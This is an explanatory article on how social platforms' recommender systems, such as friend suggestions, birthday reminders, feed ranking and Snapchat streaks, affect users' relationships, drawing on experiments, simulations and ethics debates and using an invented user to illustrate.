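# How recommender systems change social ties, and when their help becomes manipulation

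## How platforms choose people, prompts and posts

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for each user. Online shops use them to pick products, and streaming services to pick films. On a social platform, the items include other people. The software suggests people to befriend, chooses which reminders to send to a user's phone, brings back old photos and orders friends' posts.

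Platforms choose what to show people partly because there is too much to show. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, says most people have more in their Facebook Feed than they could browse in one session. There are even more potential friends. VK, a Russian social network, has a friendship graph (a map of who has befriended whom) with 194 million users and 28 billion connections. A phone screen has room for only a handful of names, and large platforms usually choose what to show by predicting how the user will respond.

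### The recommendation loop

A recommender system gathers candidates, predicts the user's response to each one, ranks them and shows a few. It then records what the user does and uses those records as training data for the next round of predictions.

*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes how VK chooses friend suggestions. The first stage selects candidates, partly by looking at shared friends, and the second scores each one. The engineers trained the scoring model on 1.4 billion occasions when VK had shown someone a suggestion. Each counted as a success if the user added the friend and as a failure if the user ignored or hid the suggestion. The training did not take into account whether the two people later spoke to each other.

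The model ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one about 63% of the time on newer records, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only age, gender and number of friends reached 52%, so most of the useful information came from the network itself.

Gathering candidates matters as much as scoring them, because anyone left out at this stage cannot be recommended. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on people recommendations for LinkedIn's Premium members, reports a test in which engineers changed only how they gathered candidates. Clicks per recommendation shown rose by 7.5%.

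Feeds usually need several predictions for each item. The code that X released in May 2026 for its "For You" feed estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking a post, replying to it, lingering on it and blocking its author. It then adds them up:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Actions such as blocking and reporting carry negative weights. The model estimates how likely each action is, but someone at the company has to choose the weights. X's description of the code gives their signs but not their sizes, which can determine which post ranks first. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A more provocative post, with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, scores 0.40 and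 ranks first. If a reply counts only 5, the order reverses.

Companies use the term "engagement" for recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. They often try to maximise it because software can measure it immediately for every user.

The loop also changes its own training data. A suggestion leads to a new friendship, the friendship brings new posts into the feed, and the next model trains on the changed network and feed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) simulates this process in a small artificial network. Without retraining, the recommender's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.71 by the fiftieth step, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since the simulated users also found one another without recommendations.

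### One user's day

Ruth, an invented user, is a physiotherapist who moved from Leeds to Bristol three years ago. She has 240 Facebook friends and opens the app every day.

The app suggests Colin to Ruth, who has nine friends in common with him. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a public description last updated in December 2024, the software gathers people such as friends of friends and members of the same groups, then scores them by how likely the user is to engage with each. For someone as active as Ruth, it predicts whether she will send a request, whether the other person will accept, and whether she will go on to send more requests from the same row of suggestions. The inputs include whether Colin has uploaded her contact details and how many requests he has left unanswered.

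Acceptance matters because both people must agree to a Facebook friendship. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a survey of recommendation that serves several parties at once, notes that users consider how the other person is likely to react before they send a request. Ruth may hesitate to send Colin a request solely because of how he might react.

Social connections can increase the time people spend on a platform. At VK, Utushkin and colleagues tested their new model on live traffic for two weeks. Friend additions from suggestions rose by 16%, and time spent in the content feed rose by 0.28%. They attribute the extra time to the content that the extra friends brought. *ConnectionMind* (2026) describes a Meta system that uses social connections to recommend videos, and reports 0.43% more watch time than with the existing system. The new system also added a language model, so the result does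 not show how much of the gain came from the connections.

At eleven, Ruth's phone buzzes with a reminder that it is the birthday of Petra, a school friend. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, updated in March 2025, lists birthday reminders as one type of notification. Before sending one to a phone, the software predicts how likely the user is to click it, to open the app afterwards, and to be annoyed enough to switch off push notifications. One prediction is labelled as the likelihood that the user wants the notification, but its listed inputs are things like past clicks, the device and the time since the last visit. A click brings Ruth back to Facebook, and the company loses an easy way to do that if she switches notifications off. None of the listed predictions covers whether she will write to Petra or whether Petra would like to hear from her.

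In the afternoon, Ruth sees an old beach photo of herself with Anna, a close friend until the two fell out. The best account of how such photos reach a user is Facebook's *Engineering for nostalgia* (2016), about the feature then called On This Day. The software filtered out former partners and people the user had blocked. It ranked the remaining memories with a model that learned from what people shared and dismissed, and it used image recognition to identify what photos showed, such as a cat or a ski slope. Ruth never blocked Anna, so a filter like this would let the photo through. Facebook's engineers acknowledged that they could not predict how a person would react to a particular memory years later. If Ruth shares a memory, the company gets a new post to show her friends.

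Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how the software collects the available posts from a user's friends, Pages and groups, uses a quick model to cut them to about 500, and scores those. The software predicts, among other things, whether the user will scroll past a post, whether they strongly intend to engage with a particular friend, and how long they would stay on an outside website after clicking a link. Users can switch to a view that shows the newest posts first. Longer sessions leave more room for advertising, and X's code includes a component that places ads among the posts.

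### Tie strength and triadic closure

Long before social media, sociologists described why shared friends, like Colin's nine, are useful evidence. The first idea is tie strength, or how close two people are. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) treated it as a mixture of time spent together, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and favours exchanged. He argued that the stronger the tie between two people, the more their circles of friends overlap. A platform can't measure confiding directly, but it can count mutual contacts and messages.

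The number of mutual friends can be a poor measure of how close two people are. Ruth shares nine friends with Colin because they once worked at the same clinic, but only one with her closest friend in Bristol, who hardly uses Facebook.

The second idea is triadic closure, the tendency of two people who share a contact to become connected themselves. *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation* (Sun and Taylor, 2019) examines about 50 million cases in which a user of a large social network looked at the profile of someone who was not yet a friend. Pairs with a mutual friend went on to connect about six times as often as pairs without one. The mutual friend may not have caused this difference, because some of those pairs had probably already met, at work or at a party, and the shared contact only reflects that meeting.

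### Exposure, behaviour, recorded ties and preferences

A recommender system may change four things that are easy to confuse. Exposure is what appears on Ruth's screen. Behaviour is what she does. Recorded ties are the connections in the platform's database. Preferences are what she wants or values.

When Colin's profile appears on her screen, her exposure changes, but usually nothing follows. In Sun and Taylor's data, only 0.92% of profile views led to a friend request, which is a change in behaviour. Recipients accepted about 34% of those requests, creating a recorded tie.

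If Ruth sends the request and Colin accepts, the database records a friendship, but the two may never exchange a word. Sun and Taylor themselves warn that connections on such sites, which they call "articulated" friendships, may be weaker on average than friendships offline. Friendships can also be closer than the platform's data suggests. Ruth sees her Bristol friend every week, and the platform has almost no sign of it.

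Preferences are the hardest to establish. Suppose that a month later Ruth replies to Colin's posts most evenings. She may have grown fond of him, or she may be replying because the feed now puts his posts at the top, or because he replied to hers and she feels she ought to. Her replies would look the same in the record in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask her or watch whether she seeks Colin out when nothing prompts her to.

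A preference can also change while leaving little or no record. The beach photo might make Ruth miss Anna for the first time in years. If she puts the phone down without touching the screen, the software has at most a pause to learn from.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even where something has clearly changed, the recommendation may not be the cause. Ruth and Colin have nine friends in common and could have met again at a colleague's leaving party. The system suggested Colin because it predicted that Ruth would add him, so a high success rate may mean that the software is good at picking out friendships that were about to form anyway. *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017) cites research on Amazon which found that 75% of clicks on recommended products would probably have happened without the recommendation. That estimate comes from observational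 data, and the share for friend recommendations could be quite different.

The difference that matters is between what Ruth did and what she would have done without the suggestion, and nobody can observe both. Comparing her with her past self is a poor substitute, because she has since changed cities. Comparing her with people who ignore friend suggestions doesn't help much either, because they may be shyer or may have all the friends they want.

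Randomisation deals with this by assigning at random who sees a feature. With enough people, those who see it and those who don't are alike on average, even in ways no one has measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the feature. Sun and Taylor randomised what a site displayed when a user looked at a stranger's profile. Each thing the user and the stranger had in common, such as a hometown or a liked page, was shown or hidden at random.

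Among pairs with no mutual friend, displaying a single shared item raised the rate of new friendships by 7.3%. For pairs with two shared items, displaying both raised it by 10.3%. These are relative increases on a very low base, and the first amounts to roughly six extra friendships per 100,000 profile views. Without the experiment, a researcher might have concluded that the display didn't help, because pairs with more in common connected no more often than other pairs, and perhaps slightly less. Among pairs with a mutual friend, a researcher might instead have overestimated the effect, because those with more in common connected more often, yet displaying the information made little or no difference.

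Random assignment is less reliable on a social network because people in the comparison group have friends in the treatment group, whose behaviour can affect them. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) measured this effect. About 80,000 members kept their usual feed, but LinkedIn gave the contacts of half of them a different mix of posts, which led those contacts to comment, like and reshare more. Engagement among that half of the members rose by 3.1%. An ordinary experiment would have treated them as unaffected. Randomising whole clusters of connected people reduces the problem.

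A simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter can run the same network with and without recommendations. Koley and Digrajkar chose simulation for this reason, though their artificial users befriend one another according to equations the researchers wrote.

The VK test showed that behaviour and recorded ties changed over two weeks, but it did not measure whether people were glad of their new friends.

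Each feature therefore raises two questions. The first is what it changed (exposure, behaviour, recorded ties or preferences) compared with what would have happened without it. The second is whether that change was help or manipulation, a distinction that philosophers and European law draw in several different ways. A good experiment can answer much of the first question and leave the second open. For example, a 16% rise in friend additions doesn't show whether Ruth had been hoping to find Colin again or pressed the button to make the suggestion go away.

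## Friend suggestions on Facebook and LinkedIn

Facebook launched "People You May Know", which suggests possible friends to users, on 26 March 2008. Outsiders can't see a company's experiments on such a feature, but they can sometimes detect its launch in data collected for another purpose. Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (2016), detected this launch in a record of friendships among Facebook users in New Orleans.

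### The launch of "People You May Know"

Other researchers had gathered the New Orleans data by starting from one user and working outwards through lists of friends. They could open only visible profiles, and estimated that they had reached 52% of the network's users. After Malik and Pfeffer removed duplicates, the data contained 817,090 friendships. They assumed that friendships without a date had existed from the start.

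Before the feature launched, the users in the data made an average of 314 new friendships a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimate that it added between 201 and 319 a day, depending on how much weight they gave to days far from the launch. That is an increase of between 64% and a doubling. In their summary, they describe a near doubling, which fits their higher estimates better.

The new friendships also tended to join people with more friends in common. When two people connect, their link completes a triangle with each mutual friend. The average number of triangles per new link within the data rose by 63%, from about 6.0 before the launch to 9.9 just afterwards.

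Malik and Pfeffer got these figures using regression discontinuity. They fitted one curve to the days before the launch and another to the days after it, then measured the gap between the curves on launch day. The method assumes that the first curve would have continued smoothly without the launch. Researchers more often use it to compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the pass mark in an exam, where it is largely luck which side someone lands on. A date is a weaker cutoff because all users cross it together, so the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed that day.

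An outsider can see a break in the data without knowing what caused it. Facebook might, for example, have redesigned a page or started sending more invitation emails in the same week. Malik and Pfeffer faced this problem in their other case, where average film ratings on Netflix jumped by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale around 12 March 2004. They could find no public record of a change at that time, and Netflix did not answer their request for information.

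Later changes can also distort the estimate. On 20 July 2008 Facebook introduced a design that made friends' posts easier to see, and a wider window of days around the launch gives more weight to the period after that redesign. The uncertainty is probably larger than the calculated margins, because the method treats each day as independent when busy days tend to follow busy days.

Malik and Pfeffer checked their result by repeating the analysis with false launch dates. Triangles per link showed a clear break only for seven consecutive dates, from two days before the real launch to four days after it. The change in triangles is also harder to attribute to other causes than the change in friendships. A feature that suggests friends of friends would shift friendships overnight towards pairs with many friends in common. A wave of new users or a burst of invitation emails could raise the number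 of friendships but would not obviously cause that shift.

An earlier analysis by Zignani and colleagues, which Malik and Pfeffer discuss, found that about 60% of the extra links joined people who could have become Facebook friends more than six months before, and 20% joined people who could have done so more than a year before. Many of these friendships were therefore not about to form anyway. The figures also suggest that users were working through a backlog of old classmates and colleagues. Because a backlog runs out and the method measures only the jump at the launch, the result does not establish a permanent doubling.

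### Whether a mutual contact persuades people

Facebook's software suggested people with mutual friends, so the new links predictably closed triangles. This doesn't show whether a mutual friend makes someone more willing to connect. Ruth might accept Colin's friend request because nine people she likes are friends with him, or because she remembers him from the clinic.

*The invisible handshake* (Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, 2025) describes an experiment on X that separates the two. The researchers created human-looking accounts and used them to follow ordinary, active users, some of whom followed back. They then searched those users' followers for thousands of people who had no connection to the research accounts.

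Suppose Tom has followed a research account back, and Maya follows Tom. The research account now follows Maya. If she opens its profile, X shows her that Tom follows it. For a randomly chosen control group, the researchers first had the account block Tom and immediately unblock him, which removed the link between Tom and the account. Someone in Maya's position then saw the same kind of profile without Tom's name on it. In another version of the control, the account that followed Maya had never been linked to Tom.

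People who could see a mutual contact were 35% more likely to follow back, so if 100 out of 1,000 people would have followed back without the mutual contact, 135 would do so with it. *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, the paper on the experiment, reports that the effect was larger when the person had interacted more with the mutual contact. This fits Granovetter's argument that triangles are especially likely to close when the existing ties are strong.

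The 35% is much smaller than the differences researchers find when they compare pairs with and without mutual contacts. In Sun and Taylor's data, pairs with a mutual friend connected about six times as often as other pairs. The two figures come from different sites and measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Mosleh and colleagues attribute the difference to other causes of friendship, such as shared interests, which usually come with a mutual friend and which the experiment removed. Maya couldn't have met the account's owner at one of Tom's parties, because the account didn't belong to a real person. The experiment also showed her only one mutual contact, while real pairs often have several.

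Mutual contacts can also connect people by passing on posts. Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) find that this is one reason triangles close on Twitter (now X). If Tom often reposts a stranger, Maya may follow the stranger because she likes the posts, whether or not she notices that Tom follows them. A ranked feed can have a similar effect.

The number of mutual friends helps the software predict which users will connect, and showing that number beside a suggestion makes users somewhat more likely to connect. If a platform displays the number and then measures how well it predicts acceptance, the result partly reflects the effect of displaying it.

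### The LinkedIn experiments

Following an account on X takes almost no effort and may lead to nothing. LinkedIn, the professional network, could trace the effects of its suggestions on people's jobs. A team led by Karthik Rajkumar and Guillaume Saint-Jacques of LinkedIn, with researchers from MIT, Harvard Business School and Stanford, published the results in *Science* (UPI, 2022).

LinkedIn ran the experiments on more than 20 million members in two waves. In 2015 it varied the suggestions shown to more than 4 million people, nearly all of them in the United States, who went on to make 19 million new connections. In 2019 it did the same for more than 16 million people around the world, who made about 2 billion new connections. Members in the second wave also sent more than 70 million job applications and found 600,000 new jobs. These totals cover all participants, and most of those who found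 jobs might have done so whatever LinkedIn suggested.

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" combined three predictions about each pair of members: whether the first would send an invitation, whether the second would accept, and how much the two would interact once connected. Engineers created several versions by changing these predictions, their weights and the data used to make them, and LinkedIn assigned members to versions at random. The number of mutual connections was among the most important inputs, so some versions led people to add more weak ties and others more strong ones. Some also led people to add more connections overall. With many versions to compare, the team could separate the effect of the kind of tie from the effect of having more ties.

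The team measured tie strength in two ways. One compares the contacts that two people share with all the contacts they have between them:

strength = mutual contacts ÷ (first person's contacts + second person's contacts − mutual contacts − 2)

If Ruth has 240 contacts, Colin has 160 and they share nine, the strength of their tie is 9 ÷ (240 + 160 − 9 − 2), or about 0.023. Subtracting the 2 leaves Ruth and Colin themselves out of the count. If Colin had 900 contacts, the same nine shared contacts would give only 0.008. The team's other measure was the number of messages two people exchanged, which it could count only after they had connected.

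The team counted a connection as having led to a job when one member joined a company where the other had already worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Nobody checked whether the contact had mentioned the job or recommended the new hire. Two physiotherapists in the same city may end up at the same clinic by coincidence, and random assignment does not entirely remove this problem, because the rule counts only connected pairs.

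The team first measured how many extra weak and strong ties each version of the software produced, then tested whether those extra ties, which resulted from the random assignment, were associated with more job moves. This technique, called instrumental variables, excludes the ties people would have made anyway. It works only if the versions affected jobs solely through the new ties. The team found no considerable differences between the groups in how much they posted, commented or messaged, and the experiments did not change LinkedIn's job recommendations.

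In the experiment, moderately weak ties were the most likely to lead to a job. A new connection became more likely to lead to one as the number of mutual contacts rose from zero to about ten, and less likely beyond that. A simple comparison of members' connections, without the experiment, suggests instead that strong ties are the most useful for finding work, as large studies of Facebook data had also found.

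Measuring tie strength by the number of messages exchanged gave a different result. The connections with the least contact helped most with job moves and those with the most contact helped least, with little difference in the middle of the range. The most useful tie strength therefore depends on how strength is measured.

Granovetter's theory explains the right-hand side of the U. People who share most of their contacts tend to hear about the same vacancies, so they have little news for each other. The left-hand side is harder to explain. Perhaps a contact with no mutual connections has less reason to help, or works in too distant a field. Coincidences, such as two physiotherapists happening to join the same clinic, should be most common among people who share many contacts, so they probably do not explain why those ties did worse.

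The estimated chance that any single new tie would lead to a job move was well under 1%. The U shape depends on analyzing ties individually. When the team added up the results for each member, medium-strength ties again came out best, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell weak, medium and strong ties apart.

The value of weak ties also varied between industries. For this comparison, the team could use only job applications from the three months after the 2019 experiment, because too little time had passed to observe job moves. Overall, extra weak ties led people to apply for more jobs. They increased applications more than strong ties did in industries that rely heavily on software, use more robots or allow more work from home. Strong ties led to more applications in industries with less software and fewer robots. These differences in applications may not carry over to who gets hired.

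The members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than other LinkedIn members and more active in looking for work. Compared with the workforce as a whole, LinkedIn has a larger share of people in finance, technology and professional services, and a smaller share in retail and wholesale. The results may not hold for people unlike these members, such as warehouse workers who find jobs through relatives.

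Two people with many mutual contacts are an easy match to predict, and two people who exchange many messages produce the engagement that platforms measure. But the experiment suggests that neither mutual contacts nor frequent messaging is the best guide to which connections will help a member find a new job. Software that ranks suggestions by expected messages could succeed by that measure while steering members away from the connections most likely to help them.

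### Whether members should have known

Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, objected in The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* that LinkedIn did not tell members they were part of an experiment. In most research on people in the United States, participants learn about the risks and can refuse to take part, but LinkedIn's members could do neither. The company's policies allowed it to use their data for research, but members would have had to read 46 pages to find that out, and anyone who disagreed could only close their account.

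Participants sometimes behave differently if they know the purpose of a study. Klugman points out that the accepted practice in such cases is for people to agree to take part without hearing all the details, and for the researchers to explain everything afterwards. LinkedIn did not do that either. As a private company, it was not legally bound by the usual rules. MIT's ethics board did approve the study, though Klugman wonders what its members discussed.

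The objection is more serious because LinkedIn varied something that affects people's chances of finding work. Jordan News' *LinkedIn ran social experiments on 20 million users over five years* reported that the tests could have affected some members' livelihoods. In Information Age's *Secret study conducted on 20 million LinkedIn users*, Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, said the findings suggest that some users had better access to job opportunities than others, and that researchers need to think about such long-term consequences.

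LinkedIn replied that it had "acted consistently with" its user agreement, its privacy policy and members' settings. It also said the study used "non-invasive" methods "without any experimentation on members". The company may have meant that the team only analysed old tests and did not itself change anything for members. But those tests gave people different suggestions at random, and the study needed that randomness to reach its conclusions. The researchers themselves called the tests "large-scale randomized experiments".

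A better defence than the one in LinkedIn's statement is that any version of the software, even a single version for everyone, would have helped some members more than others. It was also unclear which version would be best for people looking for work, because by the time of the second wave, Granovetter's theory suggested that weak ties were more useful, while the large Facebook studies suggested that strong ones were. If this is right, LinkedIn was not knowingly giving anyone worse suggestions, and the experiment produced knowledge that could improve them for everybody.

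That defence is stronger against the charge of unfairness than against the charge of secrecy. A short notice after each wave would have left the results intact and let members decide whether to take part in the next one.

### Minorities and segregation

Experiments on individual members can't easily show what happens when millions of people receive suggestions for years and each new link affects later suggestions. Researchers therefore simulate this process, usually with two groups of unequal size and some homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves.

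Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, simulated networks of 1,000 users, 30% of whom belonged to a minority. In each round, the software suggested one person to each user. The user always accepted, then dropped an existing link at random to keep the total constant. They ran 30 rounds with each of five recommendation methods, including one that suggests people two links away and one that Twitter had used.

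All five methods closed more triangles, meaning they linked people who already had a connection in common. Four also gave more links to people who were already popular. The fifth, Node2Vec, spread new links more evenly. It turns each user's position in the network into a list of numbers and suggests people with similar numbers.

Ferrara and colleagues ranked users by a score that rises when other high-scoring users link to them, then measured the minority's share of the top 10%. Friend-of-a-friend suggestions usually left this share about the same, but large changes were more often decreases. The share fell most when both groups initially linked mainly to each other.

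This is probably because two steps through such a well-mixed network usually lead back to a user's own group. A majority user follows a minority user, who mostly follows majority users, so the software suggests another member of the majority. Minority users had ranked highly because so many majority users linked to them, and the new suggestions took some of those links away.

When both groups preferred their own members equally strongly, friend-of-a-friend methods again favoured the majority. But when the minority had the stronger preference, the same methods could make it more visible. A platform therefore cannot tell from its software's design alone whether a minority will gain or lose visibility. Ferrara and colleagues did not test their results on real networks, where users turn down most suggestions.

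Being seen is only one of the things that matter to a minority. Another is whether its members have ties to the rest of the network at all. Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, measured this with a simple index:

index = (links between groups − links within groups) ÷ all links

The measure runs from −1, when no connections cross the divide between the groups, to +1, when all of them do. If the minority makes up 20% of the population and people have no preference for their own group, the measure is −0.36, because most of the people anyone could meet belong to the majority.

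In their simulation, 5,000 people joined a network one after another and made three links each. Each newcomer picked a first contact from the whole network, then picked each later one either from the whole network or only from friends of friends, with a probability that the researchers varied. Linking to friends of friends reduced segregation when people chose among them without regard to group, because a person with even one friend in the other group meets more of its members through that friend. When people also preferred their own group among friends of friends, the benefit disappeared, although segregation did not get worse.

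Connecting people who shared a friend usually made the number of links more unequal across the whole population. Popular people appear on more friend lists, so they turn up more often as friends of friends, even if nobody is looking for them. De Vaan and Wang's *Micro-Structural Foundations of Network Inequality* reports similar evidence from an experiment at a conference, which made mutual contacts easy to see for some attendees and hid them from others. The tendency of well-connected people to become even better connected almost vanished when mutual contacts were hidden.

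Bachmann and colleagues also compared their model with fifty years of collaboration and citation records in physics and computer science, where women are a minority. The records best matched the version in which people favoured both their own group and popular colleagues, even when choosing among friends of friends. The version in which mutual contacts reduce segregation matched less well. However, these scientists' networks grew mostly without friend-suggestion software, and a platform could design its suggestions to ignore group membership.

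### Polarisation

The simulations of minorities keep each person's group fixed. Other simulations let people change their opinions, so friend suggestions could drive a population into opposing camps.

Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, simulated software that suggests contacts and can favour people with similar opinions, people with mutual contacts, or a mixture of the two. Users accept one suggestion per round, drop one old link and move towards the average opinion of their contacts. The researchers also varied how strongly the software favours the best matches. For example, at a mild setting, someone with ten mutual contacts is about three times as likely to be suggested as someone with one. At a middle setting they are about ten times as likely, and at a strong one about a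 thousand times.

Suggestions based on similar opinions and suggestions based on mutual contacts both produced polarisation when the software favoured the best matches strongly enough. Opinion-based suggestions split the population more easily, typically into two camps of similar size with no links between them. Contact-based suggestions needed a stronger preference for the best matches, and left one large group with many small ones cut off from it. Combining the two gave the mildest results. When the software relied strongly on similar opinions, adding a weak preference for mutual contacts kept the network connected and made opinions less extreme.

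Recommending people through mutual contacts had worse effects in another simulation, *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026). It compares letting people connect with anyone who shares their opinion to letting them connect only through friends of friends. The friend-of-a-friend rule increased polarisation and broke the network into many pieces. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (2021) tests the opposite approach, linking people whose contacts differ. These links made opinions more moderate overall, although some simulated users move away from people they disagree with rather than towards them.

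In both friend-of-a-friend simulations, relying heavily on mutual contacts can leave small groups cut off. The results differ on whether it polarises opinion more than the alternative, and the answer depends partly on how the researchers assume people change their minds. In the model of Dantas Franco and colleagues, everyone would end up agreeing if the links were random, so any lasting disagreement has to come from the suggestions, whereas real people disagree for many other reasons.

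Evidence from outside simulations is inconclusive. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review of research on recommender systems and polarisation, finds the most direct evidence for effects on what people see, and weaker and less consistent evidence for effects on their relationships and attitudes.

### What a recorded link leaves out

All these studies count links, and a link can mean very little. In the experiment on X, every follow-back counted went to an account with no real person behind it. These follow-backs are good evidence about what makes people click "follow", but they involved no friendship.

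A lack of contact also doesn't show that a link is worthless. On LinkedIn, the connections with the fewest messages helped people change jobs the most. Ruth might gladly keep Colin as a contact for years without writing to him, then ask him about a vacancy at his clinic. But she might also accept a suggestion out of politeness and regret it, particularly if the mutual contacts connect her to an ex-partner's relatives.

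A link can also change the relationship it is supposed to record. Once Ruth and Colin are connected, they see more of each other's posts and have more occasions to reply. Malik and Pfeffer make this point about social media data in general and note that the results can be good or bad, citing one study of people growing closer on Facebook and another of bullying there. A researcher who finds Ruth and Colin talking every week can't assume that the software merely found an existing friendship.

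New friends may also take time away from old ones. Several of the simulations assume this by making users drop a link whenever they add one, but real users rarely need to delete anybody. Ruth can keep all 240 friends on her list and stop replying to some of them. To test whether this happens, researchers could vary people's suggestions at random and ask them a year later whom they see, whom they would call for help and whom they have lost touch with. Their answers about friends who were never suggested would matter as much as their answers about friends who were.

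## Birthday reminders, streaks and suggested replies

Friend suggestions lengthen a user's list of contacts. Platforms also prompt users to contact friends they already have, using features such as birthday reminders and streaks, which are counters that go up each day two people send each other something. Some apps suggest the words to send.

### Birthday reminders

The New Orleans records that Malik and Pfeffer used came from *On the Evolution of User Interaction in Facebook* (2009). In that study, Viswanath, Mislove and colleagues examined how often Facebook friends contacted each other by posting on each other's walls, the message boards that profiles had at the time. They reported 60,290 users and 838,092 wall posts. *Errata for “On the Evolution of User Interaction in Facebook”* (2009) corrected these totals to 63,731 and 876,993, because the original counts came from a smaller version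 of the data. It also corrected the share of friendships with any wall posts from 12.2% to 23.7%. The corrections did not affect the birthday results.

Among pairs who had written on each other's walls, the researchers could follow 59,916 for a year from the start of the friendship. Of these, 48,689 pairs (81%) exchanged five or fewer posts that year. Only 20% of these less active pairs wrote on the first day, and more than half waited over two months, although the researchers had expected them to write when they first connected and then stop. Their first posts were spread almost evenly across the year, as birthdays are. Of those first posts, 39% contained the word "birthday" or "bday", and 54% of the pairs exchanged at least one birthday message.

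Viswanath and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that over 54% of the interactions between these pairs were directly due to Facebook's birthday reminder, which appeared when users logged in. The 54% is a share of pairs, not of interactions, so it includes two people who exchanged one birthday message and four posts about football. In the results section, they write only that the pattern "could be due to" the reminder. In the introduction to an earlier draft, they attributed "over 40%" of the activity to it, although the birthday figures in the results were the same.

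Everyone in the data had the reminder, so we can't tell how many birthday messages people would have sent without it. People sent birthday greetings long before Facebook, and some of these users may have remembered the date themselves. Looking only at pairs who rarely wrote also makes birthdays seem more important, because people who write to each other once a year often do it on a birthday. Wall posts also leave out private messages and phone calls, so some of these pairs may have talked every day.

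Slightly better evidence comes from people whose friends got no reminder. *Social (Media) Graces* (2014) describes interviews with 17 people at a university in the American Midwest about the birthday posts they had received on Facebook. The three who had hidden their birthdays received an average of 28 posts in 2012, compared with 88 for all participants, and the posts they did get were longer and came from closer friends. Three people are too few to measure the effect, and people who hide their birthdays may have fewer friends. But the difference fits the idea that many people write only because of the reminder.

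The participants valued Facebook posts less than cards, mainly because they knew Facebook reminded people of birthdays. Almost half of the posts they received consisted of "Happy birthday" and perhaps a name. They barely knew the senders of 45% of them. Still, friends can ignore a reminder, and one participant called a birthday post "cheaper but better than nothing". Another compared the posts to a mother's Christmas cards, which were her only contact all year with some people on her list. Several participants were glad of an excuse to write to someone they had lost touch with, which might have felt awkward on any other day.

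The reminder made more work for people greeting close friends, because an ordinary greeting had become so easy that they felt they owed a close friend something extra, such as a message just after midnight or a private joke. More than half said they would greet a close friend publicly on Facebook and again in private. Recipients also had dozens of posts to acknowledge. Some "liked" each one or thanked everybody at once, while three felt they had to answer every post individually.

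### Snapchat streaks

Ruth loses nothing if she ignores the reminder about Petra's birthday, but Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, has a prompt that takes something away from users who ignore it.

Mohanlal (2026), in *Research into gamification on Snapchat*, explains how these "Snapstreaks" work. Two friends must each send the other a photo or video taken in the app every day. Text messages and old photos don't count. After more than three days in a row, according to the treatment provider Evolve Treatment, a flame appears beside the friend's name with a count of the days. An hourglass appears when time is running out, and if either person misses the deadline, the count falls to zero.

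For the next two days, the app offers to restore the streak for €0.99. Subscribers get a few free restorations. The payment screen preselects the subscription and shows the single payment less prominently.

Missing a day erases only the streak count. The two people are still friends on the app and can keep writing to each other. But a 300-day streak takes 300 days to rebuild, and the person who forgets loses it for both of them. Both friends can also see that a streak has broken, whereas someone would never know that a friend had ignored a reminder of their birthday.

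Mohanlal's research for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, included a survey of 300 Snapchat users aged 13 to 21 and interviews with eight. In the survey, 86% were keeping at least one streak going. Among those with streaks, 51% would mind if the other person broke one. In the same group, 33% thought they would spend less time on their phones without streaks, while 55% disagreed. A quarter of respondents had paid to restore a streak.

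Some users described sending a picture of the ceiling, or a black picture taken with the camera covered, just to keep a streak going. One said they kept up certain streaks because they were afraid the other person would get angry. Another had a friend who planned to leave his phone with someone who could continue his streak while he was at a bootcamp.

Others didn't feel this pressure. Some liked the streak count as a record of a friendship, and one would delete anyone who nagged them about a streak. 57% of respondents would keep streaks if they could choose their features. Most were content with the time they spent on Snapchat, which they used mainly to talk to friends.

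Only about 60 of the survey's respondents were under 18, so it is weaker evidence about teenagers at school than it may seem. Respondents came from a paid research panel and estimated the effect on their own screen time. Bits of Freedom also campaigns for European rules that would make such features optional. The answers are good evidence that some young people feel obliged to maintain streaks, but measuring how much streaks change what people do would require an experiment that switched them off for a random group.

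Several American states make stronger claims in court. In a complaint from June 2025, the Utah Department of Commerce (2025) alleges that alerts about expiring streaks cause anxiety, and that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, exploits young users by selling their streaks back to them. Pennsylvania, which sued in August 2026, alleges that younger users feel pressure because they associate streaks with the strength of their friendships (Fox Business, *State sues Snapchat over alleged addictive features and adult content for kids*). Snap replied that the allegations fundamentally misrepresent its platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Snap over Snapchat's teen age rating*).

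According to TechYes (2024), New Mexico's complaint quotes a Snap employee who wrote about streaks, "Wow, we should have more addicting features like this". If the quotation is accurate, at least one person at the company thought streaks were addictive, or joked that they were. The quotation doesn't show how many teenagers find streaks addictive or whether streaks harm them.

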